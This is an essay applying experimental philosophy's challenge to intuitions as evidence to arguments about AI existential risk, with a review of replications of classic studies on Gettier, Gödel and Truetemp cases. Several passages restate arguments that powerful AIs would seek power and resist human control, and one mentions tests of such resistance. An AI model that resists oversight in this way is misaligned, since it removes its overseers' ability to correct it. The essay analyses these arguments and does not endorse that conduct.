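# The experimental-philosophy challenge to intuitions as evidence, applied to AI risk

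## What counts as an intuition about AI danger

An intuition is a judgment that seems true to a person who has not consciously inferred it from their other beliefs. Philosophers often use intuitions as evidence. If a theory clashes with what seems plainly true about an imagined situation, many of them count that against the theory. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers have studied intuitions with surveys and experiments. Some now argue that intuitions shift too easily to serve as evidence, at least until the people who use them can show otherwise. This argument is called the restrictionist challenge.

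Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) draw on intuitions too. It seems obvious to some people that building machines smarter than humans is dangerous, while the claim that a technology will kill everyone seems absurd to others. Both camps also offer arguments from evidence, so the first step is to find where those arguments rely on how things seem.

### Judging a case and predicting an outcome

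Philosophers do not agree on what an intuition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) discusses nine definitions. David Lewis thought intuitions were "simply opinions". George Bealer held that an intuition is a conscious episode of its own kind, in which something seems true whether or not the person believes it. Bealer's view fits some familiar experiences. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them, and a statement may still seem true to a person who has rejected it after solving a paradox. Many psychologists prefer a looser definition, on which an intuition is any belief that a person forms without consciously inferring it from another. The usual objection is that this definition also counts perceptions and memories as intuitions. That matters little for AI danger, since nobody can see or remember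 a future catastrophe.

A more important distinction is between intuitions about cases and intuitions about what will happen. Edmund Gettier published the standard example of a case intuition in 1963. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true and well supported, yet he does not seem to *know* it. If that is right, knowledge requires more than justified true belief. The story supplies all the facts, and the reader has only to judge whether "knows" applies to them.

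A firefighter may sense which way a fire will spread, and a nurse may sense that a newborn has sepsis. These judgments also arrive without conscious reasoning, but later events show whether they were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as different in kind from the intuitions that matter in philosophy. Bealer similarly distinguished the intuition that a square cannot have five sides, which seems *necessarily* true, from a hunch about how a physical experiment will turn out, which does not.

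"This will end badly", said of AI, is a prediction, like the firefighter's hunch, so evidence that intuitions about cases are unstable does not automatically apply to it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, though, because people often use imaginary cases to elicit predictions about AI.

### The two rival intuitions

The first essay of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) includes several versions of an argument for AI risk. The shortest has one premise, that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines that can match or exceed humans across a wide range of tasks, would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith concedes that this is "very far from airtight logic" and calls it an intuition pump, a story meant to bring out an intuition. In another version, Carlsmith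 writes, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." In a third, people learn that aliens are on their way to earth, though Carlsmith points out that the comparison is weakened by the fact that humans get to build AGIs.

Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* opens with a "nagging suspicion" of the same kind. Its author imagines gorillas that accidentally created humans and now regret it, but then dismisses Hollywood's armies of spontaneously evil robots as "just silly". So one person can have both reactions, each to a different picture of the danger.

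On the other side, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity is "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the interview. Her reason was that a superintelligent system would surely care about human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. But this is itself a prediction about an unfamiliar kind of mind, and in the interview she presented it as hard to disbelieve, without further support.

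"Very unlikely" is milder than "absurd". The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng came closer to ridicule when he compared work on preventing evil AI to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The blog post *Philosophical differences* reports the remark and disagrees with it. Even this remark could be about timing, since Mars might one day be overpopulated. Swoboda and colleagues observe that sceptics have mostly made their case in the media and seldom in academic journals. That may be why the reaction tends to appear as a quip.

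### The second species argument

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) named Carlsmith's line of thought the "second species" argument. The research group AI Impacts later broke it into steps in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of something comparably bad. In the version below, a dagger marks each step that rests at least partly on how things seem.

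1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans think and coordinate better.
2. So a new "species" that did these things better than humans would come to dominate humans. †
3. Advanced AI will in effect be such a species. †
4. So AI will dominate humans.
5. If AI dominates humans, the future will lose most of its value. †

Step 1 is a claim about biology and history, and evidence can directly support or weaken it. It may be false. AI Impacts lists the rival explanation that humans owe their position more to culture, which lets them store and pass on what they learn, than to individual brainpower.

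Step 2 generalises from one instance. The pattern is hard to find among other animals. Elephants, for example, are far more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Someone who still finds the step compelling is probably thinking of the gorillas rather than of animals in general.

Step 3 combines a forecast about what AI will be able to do with a judgment that "species" is the right comparison. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* points out that a calculator outperforms every human at sums, and nobody regards calculators as rivals. This short form of the argument leaves readers to rely on their own sense of which abilities would turn a tool into a competitor.

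Step 5 comes from the same wiki page. It is easy to leave unstated because domination sounds bad by definition. Yet powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. A reader may reasonably doubt that human states are a good guide to superhuman machines, but the same doubt may apply to the comparison with gorillas.

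Ngo's fuller statement, in the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, adds to the picture a reason for each premise. Ngo argues that AIs will pursue large-scale goals because many training methods reinforce goal-directed behaviour. Those goals will conflict with human wishes by default, because human wishes are complicated and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. These are inferences, which a critic can attack one at a time. It remains open whether such an argument can avoid relying on intuitions altogether.

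### The two-premise argument

A more recent argument starts from less colourful material. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, build their analysis on two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. So AI systems will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Cappelen and colleagues use "destroy" loosely, to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a future in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AIs merely hold political control. The period is a few thousand years, and small yearly risks add up over that time, so the second premise is easier to defend than it would be for the next decade.

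Neither premise gets a dagger as it stands, because the three philosophers argue for both. For the first, they cite the predictable gains from training AI with more computing power, and the difficulty of a worldwide ban when every party wants the benefits. For the second, they argue that AIs will compete with humans for scarce resources, and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain power and resist human control. They add that human oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

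Intuition enters one level down, when they turn these considerations into probabilities. They describe four "survival stories", each a way for one of the premises to fail:

- technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research
- alignment: powerful AIs have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity
- oversight: humans reliably detect and disable the AIs that would

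Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that the stories come true, each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. Then

P(doom) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

If every chance is 50%, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If every chance is 10%, it is about 66%, and if every chance is 90%, it is one in ten thousand. The multiplication is beyond dispute, but no calculation leads from "AI companies are in a race" to a particular value of *c*. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges to alignment lower its probability of success but do not prove it will fail. The size of that reduction is a matter of judgment, and so is their view that anyone who rules out significant risk must be "unreasonably confident" in the survival stories. If the argument relies on intuition anywhere, it does so in these two judgments.

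### The Moorean shift

Suppose a sceptic about AI danger reads all this, cannot find the mistake, and still thinks the conclusion is absurd. A well-known precedent in philosophy suggests that it is not always irrational to reject the argument in this situation.

*G. E. Moore's Proof of an External World* (Ranalli, 2021) explains why sceptics about the external world think nobody can know even that they have hands: nobody can refute the hypothesis that everything is a projection of their own mind. The British philosopher G. E. Moore answered by holding up his hands. "Here is one hand", he said, "and here is another", and he concluded that external things exist. In *Proof of an External World* (1939), he insisted that this was a rigorous proof, like showing that a page contains three misprints by pointing to each one. He admitted that he could not prove the premise, because he would first have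 to prove that he was not dreaming, but he held that people can know things they cannot prove.

Moore's essay *Four Forms of Scepticism*, in his *Philosophical Papers* (1962), contains the more general idea. Bertrand Russell had argued that nobody knows for certain things like "this is a pencil". Moore counted four assumptions behind Russell's view and was inclined to accept three of them. But he was more certain that he knew it was a pencil than that any one of the four was true, so he had grounds to reject the four taken together. Philosophers call this a Moorean shift, in which a person rejects a premise of an argument because the conclusion seems more certainly false than the premises seem true.

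Both sides of the AI debate can make the move. A sceptic who holds the absurdity of extinction fixed can reason like this:

1. If AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, then AI will destroy humanity.
2. AI will not destroy humanity; the idea is absurd.
3. So at least one of the two premises is false.

The intuition of danger works just as well in the other direction. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, denies that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, on the ground that AI is "roughly a normal science" whose dangers resemble those of physics or biology, though they may be greater. Someone who holds the danger fixed can reply:

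1. If AI is roughly a normal science, then building agents smarter than humans carries only the kinds of danger that other sciences carry.
2. Building agents smarter than humans is obviously dangerous in a way that other sciences are not.
3. So AI is not a normal science.

Both schemas are logically valid, but neither explains what is wrong with the opponent's reasoning. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* does explain this in its response to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. The article replies that a machine could surpass humans in every dimension that matters. This identifies the flaw in Kelly's inference, and it would have force even for a reader with no prior sense of danger.

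A Moorean shift also commits the sceptic to high confidence in the survival stories. Under the survival-story formula, someone who insists that the chance of doom is no more than one in ten thousand, and who treats the four stories alike, must give each of them at least a 90% chance. Even a ceiling of one in a hundred requires about 68% for each. The sceptic may accept these probabilities, but needs grounds for them.

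Moore's confidence came from a hand in front of his face. The rival intuitions about AI concern events that have not happened, so neither side can claim the same confidence just by copying the form of his argument. Moore himself left the key question open, asking "how on earth is it to be decided" which of two conflicting things it is rational to be more certain of.

One way to make progress is to test the competing judgments, for instance by checking whether they change with the wording. Experimental philosophy does this for the judgments that philosophers rely on. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, define it broadly, as the use of empirical methods for philosophical purposes. Not all of it concerns intuitions. Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, found that ethics books go missing from university libraries more often than other philosophy books. But the most familiar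 tool is a questionnaire in which participants read a short story, or vignette, and then give a judgment about it. Philosophers had asserted, for example, that most ordinary people start out thinking free will is impossible if earlier events determine everything that happens. In 2006 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found that ordinary people tended to say that someone who steals a necklace in such a world still acts of their own free will. A year later Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe found that participants tended to hold people morally responsible in a deterministic world when the story described a particular person's act in concrete detail, but tended not to when the description was abstract.

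## The argument that variation makes intuitions poor evidence

Nichols and Knobe's result is awkward for anyone who wants to test theories of free will against ordinary judgments, since the concrete and abstract stories favour opposite theories. The restrictionist challenge generalises from results of this kind:

1. Philosophers use intuitions as evidence.
2. Some of those intuitions vary with a factor such as the order of the cases, the wording of the question or the background of the person.
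3. The factor is irrelevant: it has no bearing on whether the judgment is true.
4. People who rely on intuitions cannot tell by reflection which ones the factor affects.
5. So they should restrict their use of intuitions as evidence until they can tell.

Some philosophers deny step 1 and say they argue for their verdicts instead of resting them on intuition. Step 2 depends on experiments, and most of the early ones used untrained participants. In *Loose Constitutivity and Armchair Philosophy*, Weinberg and Crowley (2009) therefore add that the challenge needs an inference from those participants to professional philosophers. Defenders of philosophical expertise resist that inference.

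The variation comes in two kinds. Sytsma and colleagues call judgments heterogeneous if they differ between people, and unstable if they change with how a case is presented. Heterogeneity raises the problem of whose judgments to prefer. Instability can affect a single person, who would have answered differently if the same question had been worded differently.

The argument needs step 4 because without it people could discard the affected intuitions and keep the rest. An example in Weinberg (2009), *On doing better, experimental-style*, suggests why sorting them this way is hard. One group read about throwing a railway switch "which will result in the death of the one innocent person". Another group read that the same act would save five people. The groups judged the act differently, and people are usually unaware of this sort of influence on their judgments.

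Philosophers have proposed ways to sort good intuitions from bad. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson recommend using intuitions carefully, and Bealer thinks that genuine intuitions have a distinctive feel. Weinberg and Crowley reply that nobody has shown that philosophers know how to be careful in the right way. Sosa and Williamson both deny experiencing the distinctive feel, and Weinberg and Crowley could not agree with each other about what an intuition feels like.

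### How much to restrict

*Analytic epistemology and experimental philosophy* (Alexander and Weinberg, 2007) contrasts restrictionism with the "proper foundation" view, on which experiments put the use of intuitions on a firmer footing. According to Bach's summary in *On the Limitations and Criticism of Experimental Philosophy*, restrictionists hold that people who use intuitions must show either that irrelevant influences never affected them or that they have corrected for those influences. Otherwise, they should stop using intuitions in contexts where errors are likely. This demand leaves much of philosophy unaffected, and philosophers who meet it can go back to using their intuitions.

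In an article of his own from the same year, Weinberg argued that every source of evidence is sometimes wrong, but that philosophers who appeal to intuitions have no tools for finding and correcting the errors. He called a source "hopeful" if it has such tools, and Seeger, in *The Critique from Experimental Philosophy*, quotes his principle that a hopeless source "ought not be trusted". On this version of the argument, variation is only a symptom of the missing tools, and a source could be hopeless even if no experiment had yet exposed its errors.

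In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Machery (2017) takes the most radical of the three positions, that philosophers should set most cases aside. He argues that most of the philosophical cases experimenters have examined elicit unreliable judgments, so most of the unexamined ones plausibly do too. When most judgments about a class of questions are plausibly unreliable, he says, people ought to suspend judgment about the whole class, except where they know of an exception. He contrasts this with the view of Alexander and Weinberg, who would let philosophers use experiments to repair their judgments.

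The strength of this argument depends largely on the size of the variation, because a judgment can shift and still be right most of the time. Suppose everyone calls an act wrong when they read about it first, but only 80% do when they read about it second. The order can't change whether the act is wrong, so if it is wrong, the average error rate across the two orders is 10%. In general, a shift of *d* percentage points guarantees only that the average error rate is at least *d*/2 percent. Joanna Demaree-Cotton, whom Sytsma and colleagues cite, doubts for a similar reason that the measured effects on moral judgments are big enough to support the challenge. Machery admits that single effects are rarely very large, but replies that several can combine.

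Machery's second argument starts from disagreement between groups. If the groups really disagree about a case and neither is better placed to judge it, both should suspend judgment. If they only mean different things by a word such as "knowledge", philosophers should find out what the others mean before building theories on their own usage. Both possibilities arise in the AI debate. Cappelen and colleagues, for instance, use "destroy" to cover more than extinction, but many readers will think only of extinction. Some of the apparent disagreement may disappear once people agree on what they are predicting.

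In *Standing Up for Philosophy*, Weinberg and Alexander (2025) drop the question of whether intuitions are reliable enough to give knowledge. They ask instead what experiments can add, beyond armchair reflection, to philosophers' use of cases. This position is more modest and easier to defend because it does not require calculating the error rate of philosophical intuition as a whole.

### Undercutting an intuition

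All these versions attack the support for a belief and leave open whether the belief is true. Suppose a wall looks red. If the painter says it is white, that is a reason to think it is not red, which philosophers call a rebutting defeater. If someone instead points out that a red lamp is shining on the wall, that is an undercutting defeater, because the wall may still be red but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

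When an order effect leads people to give opposite answers to the same question, at least one answer is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. Weinberg says that the particular cases with evidence of inappropriate sensitivity face "an actual defeater", though further investigation may remove it.

So experiments that undercut the intuition that smarter-than-human machines are dangerous do not show that the machines are safe, and experiments that undercut the intuition that human extinction from AI is absurd do not give a reason to expect it. In both cases people have to rely on their other evidence.

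Phenomenal conservatism, a view defended by the philosopher Michael Huemer, holds that if something seems true to a person, that person has at least some justification for believing it as long as there is no defeater. The principle applies to what people see and remember as well as to their intuitions, so on this view an intuition needs no defence until there is a defeater.

Phenomenal conservatives and restrictionists can agree that an experiment can be a defeater for the intuitions it tested. Their dispute is about untested intuitions. Machery would say that a bad record among tested cases is a defeater for the others, and a conservative could agree if the tested cases were a fair sample. Weinberg's 2007 principle is harder to reconcile with conservatism, because it rules out trusting a source that has no means of correction, even before anyone has found an error.

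Under phenomenal conservatism, people to whom superhuman machines seem dangerous and people to whom extinction seems absurd both have some justification for their beliefs. That justification may be very slight, though, and each group soon meets people with the contrary impression, a disagreement for which the principle provides no rule about who should change their mind.

### The objection that perception errs too

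Williamson thinks the challenge, taken seriously, would prove too much. Eyewitnesses often contradict each other about recent events, yet it would be foolish to conclude that perception is not a source of knowledge. In a passage Weinberg quotes, Williamson says ignoring the evidence of thought experiments would be the same kind of mistake. He sees disagreement as a reason for caution, but thinks philosophers are already cautious.

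Weinberg answers that restrictionists start from evidence of errors in judgments much like the ones philosophers use, while traditional sceptics about the external world start from the bare possibility of error, such as the possibility that everything is a dream. Weinberg also thinks that Williamson makes living with variation sound too easy. Scientists introduced double-blind methods to keep their expectations out of their results, and lawyers still argue about how to handle eyewitness testimony. Psychologists gave up introspectionism, the study of the mind through people's reports of their own experience, because no change could save it.

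When the evidence used in a practice varies in unwanted ways, its users can therefore show that the variation does not affect their conclusions, revise the practice, or abandon it. Colour vision illustrates all three options. Drivers need no help with traffic lights, because red and green are easy to tell apart. Someone who wants a subtle reading from a litmus strip may need to compare it with a colour chart. For still finer work, chemists use a pH meter instead of their eyes.

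Intuitions about AI could likewise be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. The judgment that a machine more capable than any human deserves some caution may be robust, like telling red from green. Judging whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10% requires a much finer distinction, and we have little reason to expect unaided intuition to make it.

A second form of the objection is that restrictionists refute themselves, because their argument relies on principles about what people ought to trust, and those principles seem true partly on the basis of intuition. Restrictionists usually respond by challenging only some intuitions. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, quotes Weinberg's limitation to cases that are "esoteric, unusual, far-fetched, or generally outlandish", and notes that it is hard to draw this line without being arbitrary.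 Horvath considers the debate inconclusive. Brown (2013), in *Intuitions, evidence and hopefulness*, concludes that experimental philosophers have not produced a sceptical challenge that applies to philosophical intuition in particular. Dixon, in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, argues that the premises of Machery's unreliability argument, once made precise, are either self-defeating or unjustified.

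The difficulty of drawing the line matters less for AI. A takeover by superhuman machines is far from ordinary experience, so even a narrow version of the challenge would probably apply to intuitions about it.

### Four marks of a correctable source

Weinberg's reason for trusting perception more than philosophical intuition is that people can find and correct its errors. His 2007 article lists four marks of a source with this property:

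- external corroboration: other sources can confirm its results
- internal coherence: it gives the same results for different people and on different occasions
- detectability of margins: its users can tell when it is likely to fail
- theoretical illumination: there is a scientific account of how it works

**External corroboration.** In Seeger's example, someone who sees a glass of wine can also touch and smell it. Weinberg worried that there may be "no area outside of philosophy" able to confirm philosophical intuitions in this way. Seeger finds this ambiguous. If only direct confirmation counts, logic fails too, since only intuition directly confirms that a statement implies its own double negation. If successful use elsewhere also counts, logic passes, but philosophical intuitions may pass as well. For instance, courts rely on judgments about causation and justification, and biologists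 have made good use of a distinction between selection *for* a trait and selection *of* it, which the philosopher Elliott Sober based on a thought experiment.

Bach points out that later events show whether a financial adviser or a parole expert was right, while no observation settles whether free will requires an undetermined world. "AI will kill everyone" is a prediction, so in principle events can settle it. But if it comes true, nobody will be alive to learn from it, and each year that passes without it happening is only weak evidence about a risk that Cappelen and colleagues spread over a few thousand years. Useful checks have to come from smaller predictions, such as whether AI systems resist human control in tests. Even these mostly bear on the arguments for danger, and only indirectly on whether anyone's general sense of danger is reliable.

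Intuitions about AI do badly on internal coherence, meaning agreement between people, because one camp finds obvious what the other finds ridiculous. Perrin objects in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard* that perception does no better, since a colour-blind man sees a red fire engine as rusty brown. He also argues that there is no principled way to say how much agreement is enough, because 75% is no less arbitrary than 74% or 76%. That is a good reason not to set a sharp threshold. But agreement comes in degrees, and people agree far more about the colour of fire engines than about extinction from AI.

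One person's judgments are easier to check for consistency about AI than about most philosophical topics, because people can put numbers on their predictions. Someone who gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance is committed to a 6.25% chance of doom. If the same person's gut feeling is that the chance is one in a thousand, at least one of these judgments is mistaken, though the formula cannot identify which.

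People can tell when darkness or fog makes their vision unreliable. Weinberg complains that philosophers, by contrast, have no standard way to record how tentative an intuition is, and no clear sense of which cases are too strange for intuition to handle. Perrin replies that philosophers do distinguish strong intuitions from unclear ones, much as people distinguish clear from blurred vision. That distinction would help only if the strong intuitions were also the accurate ones.

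Forecasters can at least use a standard scale, since they can report a probability. But if one confidently reports a 1% chance of disaster and another a 60% chance, both answers look equally clear. People can notice, though, that superhuman AI has no precedent, which is some reason to think their intuitions about it are unreliable, whether they feel sure of disaster or sure that everything will be fine.

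**Theoretical illumination.** Scientists understand a good deal about how vision works and why it fails, but have no comparable account of philosophical intuition. Perrin thinks this cannot disqualify intuition, because people rightly trusted their eyes long before anyone could explain vision. He is right that trust doesn't require a theory, but a theory still helps because people can use it to predict where a source will go wrong.

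Machery offers part of such a theory, though he admits it is speculative. He suggests that people usually judge well whether someone knows something, or whether one event caused another, but go wrong over philosophical cases because these separate properties that normally occur together. In everyday life, for example, a justified true belief is seldom true by luck, but in Gettier's story the belief is justified and true only by luck.

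Something similar may happen with AI. Every highly intelligent being that people have met also had human needs and a human upbringing, and cared at least a little about other people. An advanced AI might have the intelligence without the rest. Melanie Mitchell's confidence that a superintelligent system would care about human values could come from expecting these properties to come together. The gorilla comparison could be persuasive for the same reason, if people assume that a more intelligent "species" must also have an animal's drive to survive and dominate. Nobody has tested this explanation for AI, but if it is correct, it weakens both intuitions.

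It is unclear how badly an intuition has to do on these marks before people should ignore it. Perrin treats all four as necessary conditions, which makes it fairly easy to show that perception fails. On Seeger's reading, a source is hopeful if it has all or most of the marks to a sufficient degree, which makes perception look much safer. Weinberg later accepted that his 2007 principle was too strong. He came to think that the need for error correction grows with the risk of error and with how easily an error could upset the conclusion.

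This revised standard is useful for AI, because the same mistake can matter much more in one estimate than in another. If all four survival stories have a 90% chance, raising one to 99% cuts the chance of doom from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand. If all four have a 10% chance, lowering one to 1% raises the chance of doom only from about 66% to about 72%. People who are confident in survival therefore need very accurate judgments to say how small the risk is, but may need much less accurate ones to say that it is small.

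### When a factor is irrelevant

Variation in judgments is sometimes appropriate. Weinberg and Crowley note that judgments about whether someone knows something ought to change with the quality of that person's evidence. Weinberg compares a judgment that never changes when it should to a thermometer that gives the same reading at every temperature. Similarly, an opinion about AI danger would be worth very little if it stayed the same whatever AI systems turned out to do.

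The argument then depends on step 3, the claim that the factor is irrelevant, and experiments alone cannot establish it. Bach makes this point about philosophy in general. An experimenter can show that a factor influences people's judgments, but calling the influence a distortion requires a further assumption, which may be hard to test when nobody knows the right answer. Some apparently irrelevant factors can affect judgments for good reasons. People who answer differently after reading another case may have learned something from it. Cultures may differ in how much they expose people to relevant facts. Even a font that is hard to read might improve judgments by making readers think harder. Bach accepts that some influences, such as changing a name to suggest a different race, surely do not lead toward the truth.

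One way to make the test more precise is to ask how the factor could be connected with the truth. Let *H* be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, *E* a person's evidence about it, and *F* the factor. Then *F* is irrelevant if it meets three conditions:

- it does not change what evidence the person has
- it does not change how well the person weighs that evidence
- it tells the person nothing further about *H*, so that P(*H* | *E*, *F*) = P(*H* | *E*)

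Profession may well fail the first condition. A machine-learning engineer has seen AI systems succeed and fail in ways that a retired teacher has not, so their judgments could differ because their evidence does. The same is true of age if younger people have used AI more or older people have lived through more failed predictions about technology. This does not show that either group is right. Someone may also have gone into AI safety because AI already seemed dangerous, in which case their job is a result of the intuition and does not support it. Whether a gap between professions counts against anyone's judgment therefore depends on what explains the gap.

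The order in which people encounter material can change their answers for good or bad reasons. Someone who reads a good argument about AI before answering a question has gained new evidence. Answering an unrelated question first provides no such evidence, so if it changes the answer, the change is suspect.

Answer format is the clearest case of an irrelevant factor. Suppose a researcher randomly splits a large group in two and asks one half for the chance of AI extinction as a percentage and the other half for the same chance as "1 in *x*". Random assignment makes it unlikely that one half knows much more about AI than the other, and the format has no connection with what AI will do. If the typical answers still differ widely, differences in evidence cannot explain the gap. One format might help people think more clearly, just as a difficult font might, but then the answers in the other format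 are distorted. Either way, the gap is an undercutting defeater for at least one set of answers, and it remains one until someone works out which set is distorted.

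## What the experiments on philosophical intuitions found and which results replicated

The second step of the restrictionist argument is the claim that intuitions vary with irrelevant factors. The first evidence for it came from a few small experiments in the 2000s. Researchers have since repeated the best known of these with far more participants. Some effects disappeared and others shrank, but the effects of wording have mostly held up.

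### The founding studies

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave short stories about knowledge to undergraduates at Rutgers University and compared the answers of different ethnic groups. In one story, a Gettier case, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He is unaware that thieves recently stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

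Of 66 students of European descent, 49 (74%) chose "only believes", the usual answer among philosophers. But 13 of 23 students of East Asian descent (57%) chose "really knows", as did 14 of 23 students with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh (61%). To study social class, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich surveyed adults in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and found that people who had never attended college answered some of the stories differently from people who had. They called their results preliminary, but thought they were enough to shift the burden of proof onto philosophers who derive rules of good reasoning from "our" intuitions.

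Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-cultural Style*, studied intuitions about proper names rather than knowledge. On the descriptivist theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. On the causal-historical theory, it refers to the person at the start of the chain of speakers who passed the name on. Saul Kripke had argued against descriptivism with a story about the mathematician Kurt Gödel. In the story, a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. John has heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the man who made the discovery or the man who took the credit?

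Descriptivism implies that John is talking about Schmidt, and most philosophers find this plainly wrong. Machery and colleagues tested stories like this on undergraduates in the United States and Hong Kong, and the Americans were almost twice as likely to give Kripke's answer.

In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg tested whether the order in which people read cases affects their judgments. They used the Truetemp case, which Keith Lehrer had invented as a counterexample to reliabilism, the view that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. In their version, a falling rock knocks Charles out and rewires his brain so that his temperature estimates are always right, but he has no idea that this has happened. A few weeks later he believes that his room is 71 degrees, based only on his own estimate, and it is. Reliabilism implies that Charles knows the temperature,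 but Lehrer thought that such a person clearly does not.

About 220 students rated their agreement that Charles knows the temperature, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some read about Charles first. Others had just read a clear case of knowledge, in which Karen, a chemistry professor, learns from a leading journal that mixing two floor cleaners makes a poisonous gas. A third group had just read a clear case of ignorance, in which Dave gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and happens to be right. The average rating was 2.8 for people who read about Charles first, 2.4 after Karen and 3.2 after Dave.

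Contrast would explain this pattern, since Charles looks like a lucky guesser next to a professor and like an expert next to a gambler. Lehrer discussed ordinary examples of knowledge just before introducing Truetemp, and Swain and her colleagues suspected that this order had unintentionally influenced his readers.

### What happened to the cultural differences

The differences over Gettier cases did not replicate. Hamid Seyedsayamdost collected new answers from four groups, two online and two in person, and could not reproduce the 2001 results. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan retested the story about Jill's car and found no evidence of a cultural difference. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as a failed replication.

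Machery and Stich, who was one of the original experimenters, led a comparison of people in the United States, Japan, Brazil and India. They found the Gettier intuition in all four countries, at least for some ways of asking about it. *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017) reports a wider comparison that they made with more than thirty other co-authors. The 2001 difference was probably an accident of small samples.

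One of the 2001 cases that produced a replicable result concerns Mike, who sees a zebra at the zoo and believes that it is a zebra, but could not have told it from a cleverly painted mule. Half of the South Asian students (12 of 24) said that Mike knows it is a zebra, against 31% of the students of European descent (19 of 62). Sękowski and colleagues replicated this difference between Indians and Americans in 2021, although it had been the statistically weakest of the original findings. If the groups had not differed, a gap that large would still have turned up by chance about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for the gap between the same two groups over Jill's car. With samples this small, the strength of the original statistics was a poor guide to which result would replicate.

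The difference over names is real but smaller than it first seemed. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, Joshua Knobe pointed to two successful replications. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021), he later reanalysed the data from Noah van Dongen and colleagues' review of all the studies. Across all the stories, 56% of Western answers fitted the causal-historical theory, against 45% of Asian answers. But some stories produced no significant difference, and others produced the reverse. So the Gödel story may partly measure something else, such as how people feel about a man who takes credit for another's discovery.

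Both groups were also close to evenly split. If the causal-historical answer is always right, 44% of Western answers were wrong, and if the descriptivist answer is always right, 56% were. This disagreement within each culture is much larger than the 11-point gap between them. But it may be weaker evidence about names than it seems. Knobe cites an experiment in which Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot had people use a name instead of asking them whom it referred to, and their usage clearly fitted the causal-historical theory.

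### What happened to the Truetemp effect

The differences that Swain and her colleagues found only just reached or narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Weinberg and others repeated the experiment in 2012, participants who were less inclined to enjoy hard thinking showed a non-significant trend in the original direction. Those who enjoyed it most showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, but that sample was very small.

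Adrian Ziółkowski then ran the experiment three more times, once in Polish and twice in English, and found no effect of order. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports these attempts and describes them as "not decisive". They could have missed a small effect, and Jennifer Wright had found a similar order effect in 2010, using yes-or-no questions instead of a scale. Ziółkowski and three colleagues therefore repeated Swain's experiment and Wright's two experiments with much larger online samples. The table gives the average rating, or the share of people who said that Charles knows the temperature.

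| Experiment | After clear knowledge | Truetemp alone | After clear ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues, scale of 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Replication with 1,626 people | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Wright's first experiment | 40% | not reported | 55% |
| Replication with 740 people | 41% | 39% | 57% |
| Wright's second experiment | 57% | not reported | 84% |
| Replication with 555 people | 65% | 61% | 68% |

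The first replication nearly rules out an effect of the size that Swain reported. The third used Lehrer's text almost exactly, in which a surgeon secretly implants a device in a man's head, and found no significant differences. This is good evidence that Lehrer's earlier examples did not mislead his readers.

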